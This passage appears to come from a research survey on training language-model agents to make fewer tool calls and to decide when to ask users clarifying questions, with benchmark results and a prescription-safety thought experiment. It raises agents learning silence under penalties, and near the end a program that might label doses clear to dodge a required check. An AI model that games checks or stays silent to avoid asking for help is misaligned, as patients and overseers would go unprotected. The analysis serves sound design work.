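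OTC-PO, a well-known method for reducing tool calls, adds a tool-use penalty to the training objective, according to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026). It compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt at the same task, so the standard becomes stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, it had almost stopped calling tools after 300 training steps, making only 0.01 calls per attempt.

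Their own method, CARE-PO, sets a budget for each task before training. A language model estimates how many calls the task requires and lists the evidence that the agent should find. The cost of an attempt is

$$u = \frac{\text{calls made}}{\text{budget}} + (1 - \text{share of the evidence found})$$

with repeated calls counted twice. The reward for a correct answer is multiplied by a factor that falls from at most 1.5 to at least 0.5 as $u$ rises. With a budget of four, two calls that find all the evidence give $u = 0.5$. A lucky guess with no calls gives $u = 1$, the same as using the whole budget, so the agent gains nothing by skipping the search. A wrong answer always earns less than a correct one, however few calls it took.

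During training, the prompt contains a tag for low or high effort, and calls cost 2.25 times as much under the low tag. The user can then choose between the two settings. These were the results on GAIA, with the average number of calls per task in brackets:

| Model size | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
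| 9 billion | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27 billion | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

The OTC-PO result for the largest model comes from before its collapse. Both methods cut calls without a significant loss of accuracy here, partly because so many calls were wasted. With the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, more than half of the saving came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those attempts had failed.

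Accuracy fell more on shorter questions, where there were fewer calls to cut. On 2Wiki, OTC-PO reduced the smallest model's calls from 3.09 to 1.51 and its accuracy from 66% to 52%. With CARE-PO at low effort, the same model made 1.99 calls and kept its accuracy at about 67%. But that setting reduced the 9-billion model's accuracy from 75.8% to 63.2%, while OTC-PO reduced it only to 70.6%. A per-task budget therefore doesn't reliably preserve the calls an agent needs.

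Other researchers penalise calls mainly on easy tasks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them without tools. If a share $d$ of the attempts fail, they multiply the reward for an attempt with $k$ more calls than the shortest correct one by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta k}$$

Extra calls can reduce the reward by at most 6% when 15 of the 16 attempts fail, and by up to 94% when only one fails. On questions that need outside knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 51.6 out of 100 and made 2.08 calls, compared with 46.8 and 2.87 calls after the same type of training without a call penalty. In mathematics, its score was 63.5 rather than 60.2, but it made slightly more calls. The method also changes how the model learns from individual words, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

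*AdaTIR* (2026) also adjusts its penalty according to the difficulty of the problem. It reports 44.4% fewer tool calls and a gain of 6.6 percentage points on a mathematics competition, whereas accuracy fell by 14.2% under OTC. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the OTC agent could make three calls per problem and the AdaTIR agent only one. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only calls that exceed the number in a reference solution by more than some margin, and gives full reward for making no calls when the task needs none.

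### Language-model agents that question the user

A question to the user is closer to a request for help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained agents on questions that people had labelled as clear or ambiguous. An agent loses 0.3 points if it asks about a clear question or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. It gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, plus a separate reward if the reply makes the right answer more likely.

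One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask for clarification when questions about financial tables were ambiguous. Before training, the model never asked, and its answers scored 0.581 out of 1. Afterwards it asked about 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones, and scored 0.795. About 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous, so in 1,000 questions the model would make about 140 useful requests and 218 needless ones, and would fail to ask about 20 ambiguous questions. Most requests would be needless even though the model has learned to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones fairly well. When the rewards and penalties for when to ask were removed, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous questions.

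In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measure the value of asking the user a question. From the same point in a conversation, they let the agent continue several times with the question and several times without it, keeping the user's hidden goal the same. The value of the question is the difference in average results, after any interaction cost. A small model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is positive. The method had the highest average score in all ten tests, leading by up to 13.2 percentage points.

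The value of asking a question depends on how the agent uses the answer. An agent that ignores or misuses answers gains nothing by asking, so it could learn from early measurements of this value not to ask. Huang and colleagues therefore repeat the measurements as the agent improves.

### Does a cost on asking teach silence?

The main objection to all these costs is that, like a cost on alerts, they may teach an agent to stay silent when it is unsure, before it has learned what asking achieves. The collapse under OTC-PO shows that this can happen. In most of the successful experiments, a wrong answer only lowers a test score, so they don't show that penalizing requests for help is safe when mistakes are dangerous.

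To make the objection more precise, suppose a program that prepares prescriptions is unsure about 100 of them a day, 80 because of the wording of a label and 20 because of the dose. If it doesn't ask the pharmacist, it gets 5% of each kind wrong. The penalty is 10 points for a labelling error and 1,000 for a dosing error, so asking is worth an average of 0.5 points for a label and 50 for a dose. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar idea, expected regret, to model how people decide whether to ask a clarifying question.

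If each question deducts 1 point, a program that knows these values asks about every dose and no labels, as the designer wants. But a program that is still learning may handle its first 20 doubtful doses without asking, and there is a 36% chance that none of them goes wrong. It then has no evidence that asking about doses is useful, so even a tiny penalty keeps it from asking until it makes a dosing error.

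Penalising only the questions that proved needless hardly helps, because the program would have been right about 19 doses in 20 anyway, so the average penalty per question falls only from 1 point to 0.95. As with nuisance alerts, most justified requests look needless afterwards. Judging the situation in advance, as Li and colleagues do, works better. If a pharmacist labels the training cases in which a dose is unclear, the designer can remove the penalty for asking in those cases and penalise silence instead. Paired comparisons like those in *CLEAT* could also work, but the program would need many of them, because 95% of individual comparisons would show no benefit.

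Another reply is to limit the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. If the program can ask 20 questions a day without penalty, it has no reason to hold back until it reaches the limit, and it can keep learning what asking achieves. But on a day with 30 unclear doses, at least 10 get no answer, with an expected loss of 500 points. A program that can't yet tell which doubts matter does worse. If it picks 20 of an ordinary day's 100 doubts at random, it asks, on average, about only four of the 20 that concern doses and makes 0.8 dosing errors a day.

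The third reply is to exempt high-stakes cases, so that the program loses no points for asking about doses but still loses 1 point for asking about labels. This removes its reason to stay silent but doesn't give it a reason to ask. A program that has never seen a dosing error is indifferent between the two, like the lorry's system when warnings on a clear road had no penalty. The designer can solve this by requiring the program to ask whenever a dose is unclear. A separate check has to identify the unclear doses, because a program that did this itself might learn to classify a dose as clear to avoid the delay of asking. If the check misses two of the 20 doses and the program stays silent about them, the expected loss is 100 points a day.

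Of the three options, a mandatory exemption protects patients best in this example, because it doesn't depend on what the program has learned about rare errors. It treats a question about a dose the way MASE treats an emergency stop. The designer can still use a penalty or a budget to limit questions about labels, where a mistake does little harm.
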